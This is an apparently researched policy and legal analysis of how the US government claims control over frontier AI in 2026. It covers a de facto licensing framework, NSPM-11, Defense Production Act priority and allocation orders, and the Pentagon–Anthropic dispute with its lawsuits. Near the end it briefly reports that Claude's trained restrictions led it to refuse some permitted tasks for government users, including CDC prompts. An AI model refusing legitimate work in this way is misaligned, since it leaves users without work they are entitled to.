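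Critics argue that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. Conner (2026) uses the term in the title of an October article for the national security law publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. He had set out the reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The export controls on Anthropic work as an implicit threat to any developer that refuses a request. Conner adds that because the rules are secret, a president could in theory give one political party a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

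The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, shares this complaint with Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

The administration responds, as it did about GPT-5.6, that the order disclaims licensing and that testing and meetings are voluntary. This is formally correct, since a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order. But it is hard to reconcile with events in June, when Lutnick's letter set out who could have Mythos 5 and Anthropic itself wrote of the government's "approval". The licensing label is also imperfect, because a license normally protects its holder, and developers seem to have to seek approval without getting that protection. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, yet it received the directive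 three days after the launch.

Practice since the summer is more mixed than the critics suggest. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after concluding from its own assessment that the model might be able to attack well-protected systems. In September it released the model first to organizations in its Daybreak Access program, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By that account, OpenAI chose the first users itself. Officials may have examined the model quietly beforehand, which is the framework's purpose, but OpenAI did not appear to be waiting for government permission to launch.

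The framework could affect allied governments' early access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, by agreement with Anthropic. It is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the framework, or whether a participating developer may still show its models to foreign governments before release.

### What the June memorandum asks agencies to obtain

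On June 5, three days after the executive order, Trump signed a separate directive to the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires them to work with industry so that national security staff can use the most advanced frontier models "without delay". The agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several vendors and close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their own staff. The directive therefore treats the agencies as behind the public, which fits the Pentagon's experience with GenAI.mil much better than the idea that the government gets new models first.

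The memorandum goes further on control, requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The drafters were probably thinking of a developer that cuts off a military customer on principle, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk in March. But a service also degrades when the developer slows it down because its machines are full. If an agency's contract forbade this, the developer would have to slow other customers down instead, and the agency would have priority access.

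Whether the clause reaches that far depends on contracts that agencies have to negotiate. The memorandum binds agencies but not developers, who can refuse. The government's leverage is that agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agencies may grant waivers of up to a year.

The memorandum treats computing power differently. It gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for giving all national security agencies adequate access to advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities, if Congress provides the money. Once built and equipped with chips, these facilities would add to the government's own supply without delaying access for a developer's customers. Until then, the agencies depend on others. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in his commentary with Horowitz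 for the Council on Foreign Relations that the agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own.

### When advice on access becomes a claim on capacity

The government had come closer to claiming capacity in the spring, before either document existed. Axios reported in late April that about 50 organizations, including the NSA, had Mythos Preview and that agencies across the government were asking for it. Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, and the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was concerned about security. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the extra companies without hindering the government's own use, according to The Star's account of the Journal report, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, was among the officials who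 thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's summary of the same report.

This is the most direct evidence so far that American officials wanted to keep other users off a frontier model to protect their own access, but it is secondhand. The Journal relied on unnamed people, and Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* attributes the point about computing to only one of them. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, also lists both grounds but cites an anonymous official. No one in the administration seems to have given the reason publicly.

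An Anthropic spokesperson denied any shortage in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint." The company was preparing to sell shares, so it had reason to say this. But when Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week and then charged extra. Officials, who had been feuding with the company for months, also had their own reasons to call it short of chips.

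The worry was at least plausible if the companies' use was heavy, though lighter use would not have affected anyone else. If each of the 70 companies had run 1,000 agents around the clock to search its software for flaws, together they would have needed between 14,000 and 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, by the same rough figures as before. That is a noticeable share of a fleet equivalent to about 1.2 million older H100s at the end of 2025, much of which was used for research.

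The objection did not hold for long. By early June about 200 firms had Mythos through Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz, well above the 120 that the White House had opposed. Either more machines had become available, officials had changed their minds, or the objection had never been very firm. By then, agencies were held back instead by a lack of guidance. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, reported on June 10 that agency technology leaders complained of having no clear direction from the White House on how to get and use the model.

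If the reports are right, the White House's position in the spring was partly a claim to priority on Anthropic's computing capacity, as well as advice about safety. If Anthropic had owned twice as many chips, the security objection would have stood, because 70 more companies would still have meant 70 more places from which the model could leak, but the objection about computing would have disappeared. It would be an unusual claim, because officials were protecting access they already had and asked for no additional machines.

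Such a request does not automatically give the government more capacity. If Anthropic had turned the 70 companies away and given the machines to ordinary Claude subscribers, the NSA would have gained nothing. Mythos Preview was a special case because only invited organizations could use it, so few users competed for capacity. With a model on general sale, officials would have to restrict access for millions of customers to get the same effect, or ask the developer to reserve machines.

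By this test, the limits on GPT-5.6 were not a claim on capacity. Officials wanted time to test the model's security, the restriction lasted thirteen days, and there are no reports that any agency wanted the capacity for itself. The choice of trusted partners comes closer to such a claim. When officials help put a utility ahead of a bank, they influence who gets a scarce resource first, which resembles a mild form of allocation. But they decide only who is admitted, and each partner settles with the developer how much capacity it gets.

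When the export controls ended, Anthropic publicly committed to giving the government "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". The company gave no figure, and the allocation is for examining models, so an analyst who needs Claude for daily work could not use it. Anthropic presents the promise as its own proposal, though it made the commitment on the day the Commerce Department allowed its best model back on the market.

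## Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act

When White House officials objected in the spring to Anthropic's plan to give 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic was legally free to ignore them. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could instead have placed an order that Anthropic had to fill ahead of those companies' orders. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Title I covers priority orders and allocation. Title II, on requisition, has expired. Title III lets the government pay industry to expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power to demand information from companies. Only Title I can put the government ahead of other customers for existing capacity.

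### Which powers require a finding of scarcity

The main provision is 50 U.S.C. 4511, *Priority in contracts and orders*. Subsection (a) gives the president two powers, which he can use as he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The first lets him require that defense contracts and orders take priority over "any other contract or order", and make any person he finds capable of the work accept them. The second lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in the way and on the conditions he chooses. The priority power doesn't extend to employment contracts, so the government can use it to order work from a developer but not to hire the developer's engineers.

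Running a model for a customer is most naturally classified as a service, and a data center as a facility. Congress added services to the allocation power only in 1991. Without that amendment, officials who wanted to allocate inference would have had to allocate the buildings and machines instead.

Subsection (b) limits both powers. The president may not use them to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding both that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

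Whether the limit applies depends on the president's purpose. If the Pentagon orders a tenth of one developer's capacity for its own use, it is not controlling general distribution, even if the order hurts other customers, so it needs no scarcity findings. Officials would need those findings to decide what share of all frontier inference should go to hospitals, banks and the army. The provision's history supports this reading. According to the Code's notes, Congress kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production in 1953 but generally ended them for the civilian market, except in serious shortages.

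The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition for any use of Title I. That description is broader than the statute's text and seems inconsistent with practice. A one-page guide from NDIA, a defense trade association, explains that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a priority rating. The president plainly does not make a finding of scarcity for each of them.

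Subsection (b) leaves another gap because it mentions only "material". A government lawyer could argue that inference is a service, so officials may divide it among civilian users without making any findings. A developer could reply that the Act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, and that Congress can hardly have meant to protect buyers of copper but not buyers of computing. Trump's pandemic order of March 2020 gives the developer some support, because he made the findings for health and medical resources before giving officials control over the distribution of "such materials (including applicable services)". But he may have made them only out of caution, and no court has decided the question for AI.

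Both powers also depend on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has widened several times. The definition now covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. It would easily cover an order for AI agents to search power-grid software for flaws, but probably not an order for a model to answer taxpayers' letters.

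### How a rated order works, step by step

The Commerce Department runs the priority system for most of industry under 15 CFR part 700. Other departments hold the same power over food, energy, health resources, civil transportation and water. AI is in none of those categories, so it falls to Commerce by default. The rules also exclude certain communications services, which might matter for the network links to a data center but hardly for inference itself.

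The Commerce Department authorizes other agencies, such as the Pentagon, to place rated orders for approved programs. A valid order must include a rating, a delivery date, an authorized person's signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. "Immediately" does not count as a delivery date. If a contract lets the agency draw on a service as needed, each purchase order under it must have its own delivery date and has priority only from the day the supplier receives it. These rules are hard to apply to inference, which customers usually buy by the token without notice. An agency would do better to order a fixed number of machines or tokens per second for a period with set start and end dates.

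The rating has a level, DO or DX, and a symbol for the program, so an order for a military aircraft might be marked DO-A1. DO orders come before all unrated orders, and DX orders come before both. The Secretary of Defense gives the DX level to very few programs. Commerce can also issue a directive, which can take precedence over a DX order.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order. The DO deadline of three weeks is longer than the whole restricted preview of GPT-5.6. Orders for emergency preparedness can require an answer within 12 hours, or within six if the disaster has already happened.

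A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must reject the order, give its reasons and offer the earliest date it can manage. Commitments to unrated customers are not a sufficient reason. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, the supplier may also reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment" or if the order is for something it does not sell. The clause about terms might protect a supplier's usage policy. This issue became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

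The supplier may not charge the government more than it charges for a comparable unrated order. This could be very valuable in a shortage, because the agency gets scarce machines without bidding against other buyers.

A rated order displaces other work only when the supplier cannot otherwise meet the order's delivery date. Buyers may not use a rating to get more than they need or to get it sooner than necessary, but suppliers can rarely judge what a military program needs.

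### How a rating spreads to cloud companies and contractors

A supplier that accepts a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. In the regulation's example, a maker of navigation systems must buy semiconductors under the same DO-A3 rating as its customer's order. An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud company would likewise send that company a rated order, which the company would have to put ahead of unrated orders from its other customers. Those customers may include other AI developers, so a rated order placed with one developer could slow down a rival that has no dealings with the Pentagon.

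A company needs specific permission before using a rating to buy production equipment or expand a plant. A developer could therefore use its rating to rent more machines, but would probably need separate approval to buy chips with it. As a result, a rated order mostly moves existing capacity from one user to another in the short run.

Ratings can also reach a developer through private companies. A manufacturer building aircraft under a DO-A1 contract must use rated orders for the services it needs to fill that contract. If its engineers needed a coding model to deliver on time, it seems the manufacturer could send the model's developer a DO-A1 order for inference. Companies do not have to rate purchases below a threshold, which is at least $125,000, if they can get delivery on time without a rating. But most Pentagon contracts already carry a rating, so a good deal of demand for AI could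 gain priority this way without any official deciding that the government should get AI first.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 100 units of inference capacity. It has sold 70 to ordinary customers, uses 20 for its own research and keeps 10 spare. (The figures are invented.) The Pentagon places a DO order for 25 units and then a DX order for 50, both for the same month and on the developer's normal terms.

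The developer fills the DO order with its 10 spare units and, if it wants to protect its research, 15 units taken from customers. The 50 units for the DX order also come from customers. The DO order keeps all 25 of its units, because a DX order displaces a DO order only when the supplier cannot fill both.

| Stage | DO order | DX order | Customers | Research | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the orders | 0 | 0 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
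| After the DO order, with research protected | 25 | 0 | 55 | 20 | 0 |
| After the DX order, with research protected | 25 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| After both orders, with research cut first | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The government gets 75 units either way, but the customers keep either 5 or 25, depending on how much the developer values its research. The rules do not rank unrated customers against each other. A developer would presumably cut free users and low-priced plans first and try to keep its largest accounts, so a small company might lose its whole service while a bank's service changed little.

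### Whether priority reaches a developer's own research

The statute gives a rated defense order priority over other contracts and orders. Read literally, it gives such an order no priority over a developer's experiments or training runs, because these are not done under a contract or order. This could matter a great deal, because research uses so much of the developers' computing power.

A developer's duty to fill a priority order does not depend on which machines it uses. The president can require anyone "capable" of performing to accept an order, and a developer with 20 units running experiments is capable of supplying those units. Under the regulation, the developer can reject a delivery date only if it cannot meet that date.

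Suppose the DX order in the example were for 60 units instead of 50. The DX and DO orders would then total 85 units, but the developer has only 80 outside research. Even after cutting off all its other customers, it would have to take five units from either the DO order or its research. The regulation puts the DX order ahead of the DO order only if "business operations cannot be altered to meet both". The developer can alter its operations by pausing some experiments, so the better reading seems to be that the five units should come from research.

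A developer's best defense is the rule that a supplier may reject a rated order for an item it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some of the item, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it sold in that time, whichever is greater. A developer that had steadily sold 70% of its capacity might argue that it owes the government at most 70 units, five fewer than the combined DO and DX orders in the original example. The argument would be weak if the developer's research ran on the same models it sells to everyone.

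A developer has much stronger grounds for refusing a rated order for a model it has never released. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, tells contractors that they must accept a rated order if they normally sell the product or service. A developer that uses its best model only in its own laboratory does not sell it, so it could refuse an order for that model unless Commerce directed otherwise. An ordinary rated order therefore gives the government priority for models already on the market, which may not be the ones it most wants.

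The president can allocate facilities and services whether or not anyone has ordered them, so allocation has no such gap. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) sets out Commerce's current procedures, under which it can order a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, to take or stop a particular action, or to cap a given use. In the example, Commerce could tell the developer to hold 75 units for defense, or to use no more than 10 for research so that more customers keep their service. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must generally accept and comply with every such order, and it may not charge higher prices in response. Commerce is supposed to use allocation only where priority orders would fall short or cause severe disruption. If it reserved one developer's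 capacity for defense and left the rest of the market alone, it would probably not need the findings in subsection (b).

### Penalties and the customers who lose out

Willfully disobeying Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Anthropic spent about $10,000 on computing every eight seconds in the third quarter of 2026, so the prison term is the more serious threat to the executives who would have to sign a refusal. A developer that refused would also risk its other government business.

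Displaced customers have little recourse. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, nobody is liable for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if the order is later found invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court considered a dispute over airliners that the manufacturer had delivered late because of military demand during the Vietnam War. The court held that even informal government requests for priority could excuse the delay. A developer that slowed service to its customers at the White House's request might therefore have a defense without receiving a rated order.

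The protection covers only losses that result from compliance. If a developer used an order for 25 units as an excuse to cut 40, it would have no defense for the other 15. In the example, customers cut to 5 units might argue that they lost 20 units to the developer's research, not to the Pentagon. The developer would point to the word "indirectly" and might well win. The Act also doesn't require the government to compensate anyone for the lost service. The developer receives its normal price, and the customers have to look for service elsewhere.

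### What governments have used the Act for

Officials used Title I most heavily in the Korean War. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in July 1951, they divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian programs. Because almost every factory needed at least one of the three, officials could steer much of the economy without issuing orders for each finished product. Chips might serve the same purpose in AI, but they would be harder to allocate than copper because the same chip can run far more agents with one model than with another. Officials would have to decide whether to allocate chips, tokens or agents, and each choice would favor different developers.

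During the pandemic, the administration used Title I to give vaccine contracts priority, and FEMA used it to allocate scarce medical supplies. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA later acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act, which may have confused other agencies. Allocating inference would be harder, because officials would need to understand batch sizes, memory limits and the differences between models, and most people who understand these things work for the developers.

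In the only known use of the Act on frontier developers, President Biden relied on Title VII in October 2023 to order companies to report to the government on their training of very large models, their protection of the weights, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Such reports would help officials who later wanted to claim capacity by showing who had it, but the order did not give the government any capacity.

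Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements, in which competing companies coordinate for the national defense with some protection from antitrust law. On June 11, 2026, Trump took a step toward such agreements for munitions. In a memorandum quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he made the finding the Act requires for them, that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". AI developers could in principle use such an agreement to pool spare machines for an urgent government job without being compelled.

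Most recent activity under the Act has involved funding. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has drawn on a $1 billion fund for projects such as a gas pipeline to New York, which received $42 million in October, and upgrades to 13 coal plants. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to this kind of use. Its *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026) calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy, used by both parties under an increasingly broad idea of national defense. That broad idea would also make it easier to justify a government claim on AI capacity.

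No rated order for AI inference is publicly known. Such orders could still exist, because a rating takes up only a line or two in a contract and the Pentagon does not announce each one. The Pentagon's AI contracts may already carry DO ratings, as most of its contracts do. If so, the ratings have probably had little effect, because the known orders are too small to displace many customers.

### Expiry dates and the bill to change the Act

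Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 and let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, the main powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress extended them to December 11 in section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

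The Act is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it expires within days. Lawmakers expect to pass another stopgap funding law lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). That law would probably extend the Act too, as the September stopgap did, but Congress would have to write the extension into it.

Some priority powers would remain if the Defense Production Act lapsed. In January 1991, when the Act had expired and the Gulf War was about to begin, President George H. W. Bush delegated similar powers under the Selective Service Act and related laws to the Commerce Department. That delegation still stands. But the Selective Service Act deals with articles and materials for the armed forces, so officials probably could not use it to order a cloud service.

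The House is considering a longer renewal. On April 15, 2026, the Financial Services Committee voted 41-0 to report H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The bill's text adds an emergency condition only to subsection (b), which covers control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill more broadly, as confining Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under the text, the Pentagon could still send a developer a DO or DX order outside an emergency. Even where the condition applied, it would be a modest obstacle, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

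Some of the bill's other changes would limit the government's powers under Title I, and others would strengthen them. The bill would limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days, and raise the maximum fine under Title I to $100,000. It would also delete "or appropriate" from subsection (a), so the president would have to consider a priority order necessary for the national defense and not merely useful. But agencies could waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies" under Title I. If AI counted as a critical technology, agencies might shorten the 15 days a developer has to answer a DO order, or drop the exception for products the developer keeps for its own use. A new subcommittee would study how AI, semiconductors and other emerging technologies affect the national defense.

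The unanimous vote suggests that the bill faces little opposition in the House, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. Its sponsor, Warren Davidson of Ohio, also offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

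## Forcing a developer to serve on the government's terms: the Anthropic dispute of 2026

The priority and allocation orders described so far determine when and how much a developer must deliver. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) for a different purpose, to make Anthropic lift two limits on what the military could do with Claude.

The dispute was only about the terms of use. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's power to put its orders ahead of other customers' well established and notes that it was not at issue. The Pentagon already had the model. Defense staff had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary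 Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. After handing over a model, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. But the Pentagon lacked Anthropic's permission for two kinds of use.

### From a contract clause to a ban

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for unclassified AI work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its policy for defense customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

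On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, which required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. The memorandum set a 180-day deadline, which would have fallen in early July. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

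Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 rather than wait for July. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

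Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face covered even uses of Claude unrelated to defense work.

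The formal determination followed on March 3, supported by a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic hostile. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

As far as is publicly known, the government never issued a DPA order, but the February 27 posts did contain some compulsion. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so the government never had to say what law would have compelled it to help.

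### Who decides among lawful uses

The Pentagon holds that the law sets the limits on military action and that a supplier should not add its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Northern District of California treated this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act would probably see it as an obstacle.

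In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that a military that depends on a model faces an operational problem when the vendor reserves control over lawful uses. The problem exists even if the vendor never objects to a use, because planners cannot be sure that it won't.

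Amodei replied that Anthropic accepted the department's right to make military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the two limits on different grounds. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Any manufacturer might restrict a product for that reason, and the restriction could lapse as models improve. Anthropic's main argument on surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This is closer to an opinion about what the law should be, and here the Pentagon has the stronger claim to legitimacy, since nobody elected Amodei. But under "any lawful use," the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. Rozenshtein would rather have Congress set the rules than either side.

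The accusation that Anthropic held a veto also depends on whether the Pentagon could switch to another developer. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, and three other developers were willing to take its place. Anthropic could therefore stop the military from using Claude for two purposes, but not from pursuing those purposes. If only one developer had a good enough model, its usage policy would come much closer to a real veto.

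### The same model without the contractual limits

Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon could have made under the DPA. The more likely one was for the same Claude without the usage policy. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, because the model's weights and abilities would not change.

The government could try a priority order first. Anthropic might cite the clause in 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c) that protects a supplier's regular terms of sale, but it is arguable whether its two bans qualify. The company had relaxed other terms for defense customers, which suggests that its terms were negotiable, but the two bans had been in every version of its defense policy. Even if they qualify, the Commerce Department can override the clause.

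An allocation order would avoid that clause. The statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense, and a government lawyer would argue that dropping a usage policy is one such condition. Rozenshtein thinks this broad language arguably favors the government. But he also cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker describes the wording as the kind executive branch lawyers slip into bills "when no one is watching".

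A court would have little past practice to follow, so it could also read "conditions" more narrowly. When officials allocated copper in 1951, their conditions concerned who got the metal and for which programs. Rewriting a supplier's contract with a customer that already has all it needs would go considerably further.

Anthropic would argue that its limits are part of what it sells and that it offers no one an unrestricted Claude. It could then rely on the regulation's exception for "a service not performed", which Commerce can also override. Baker reports that agencies including FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress should have written this power clearly into the law if it meant to grant it.

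The major questions doctrine supports the same conclusion. It makes courts skeptical when the executive claims vast power from an ambiguous statute, and the Supreme Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine has less force here than it did against the tariffs, because Congress plainly wrote the DPA to direct private industry. He expects it to matter more the further a government demand goes beyond priority for an existing product.

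Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither argument is "a slam dunk". Evidence from the later lawsuit probably helps the government a little. To show that it could not sabotage the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic proved that its defense usage policy was purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing it. In a DPA case, the government could use that evidence to argue that Claude without the policy is exactly the same software.

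### A retrained model

Removing the usage policy might not be enough, because some of Claude's limits come from its training. The D.C. Circuit emphasized this in the second lawsuit. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, and notes that built-in restrictions have more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one known case in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

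A government might therefore order Anthropic to retrain the model to make sure it follows government instructions. The DPA gives some support for such an order, because its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. The government could also argue that Anthropic already provides the service of adapting models for defense, since it makes a special version of Claude for national security customers.

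Anthropic's objections are stronger here than against the first demand. A model with different weights and behavior looks much more like a new product, so the company could rely more confidently on the regulation's exception for services not performed and on the major questions doctrine. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that it wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a gap-filling procedural law, whereas the DPA expressly grants a power to compel. The government would therefore start from a better position than the FBI did, though judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something contrary to its own product.

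Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment. If a developer's training choices are editorial, an order to remove a model's objections to mass surveillance would force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. The argument is weaker against a change of contract terms, which would leave the model's answers unchanged.

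Even if the government won in court, it might not get what it wanted. Officials can check that a company has delivered a model, but it is much harder to tell whether reluctant engineers did their best work on it. Officials would also be asking for a new model from a company they had publicly accused of being likely to tamper with its models.

Because disobeying the DPA is a crime, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. A restraining order would help a developer more against a demand to retrain a model than against a demand to waive a contract clause. The developer can waive a clause in a minute, and the military could act on the waiver before a judge had reviewed the request. Retraining takes longer, so a court could stop it before the new model existed.

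The government may never need to win such a case. Baker observes that it can sometimes get a result through consultation just by having a potential power, and Rozenshtein thought the legal uncertainty might be the point of Hegseth's threat. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which refused within two days.

### A security risk that the Pentagon could not do without

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other, because a DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to the national defense, while the designation treated it as a danger. Rozenshtein raised this objection the day after the meeting. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California later counted the apparent contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage was not genuine.

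The two positions are logically compatible. A hospital with only one oxygen supplier has good reason to worry about that supplier's reliability, and the risk grows with its need for oxygen. The Pentagon could consistently say that it had come to depend on a company it couldn't count on, and that it would either bind the company by law or stop using it.

The statutes the Pentagon used are about sabotage and manipulation, but its conduct did not suggest much fear of either. It kept Claude on its systems for months during active military operations, though that alone proves little, because removing it suddenly would also have carried risks. Michael's "very close" email is harder to explain if he believed what he had written about Anthropic two days earlier. In April, officials were discussing the use of Mythos across several agencies. By the time of the California judgment, the government had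 also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

### Two lawsuits under two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, one of which sends challenges straight to the appeals court in Washington. As of early December 2026, the courts have reached opposite results.

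| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, panel of three |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Next step | Appeal of an earlier injunction, on hold in August at both sides' request | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court, filed October 13 |

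In California, Lin had blocked the government's measures in March. Her August judgment found that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the company had received no proper notice or hearing, and that the designation violated the statute and the Pentagon's own rules. Those rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon had used one by Michael, who was then negotiating the contract. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

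The Washington court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk. He cited Claude's built-in restrictions and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. Lin had examined the same incident and found that it amounted to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

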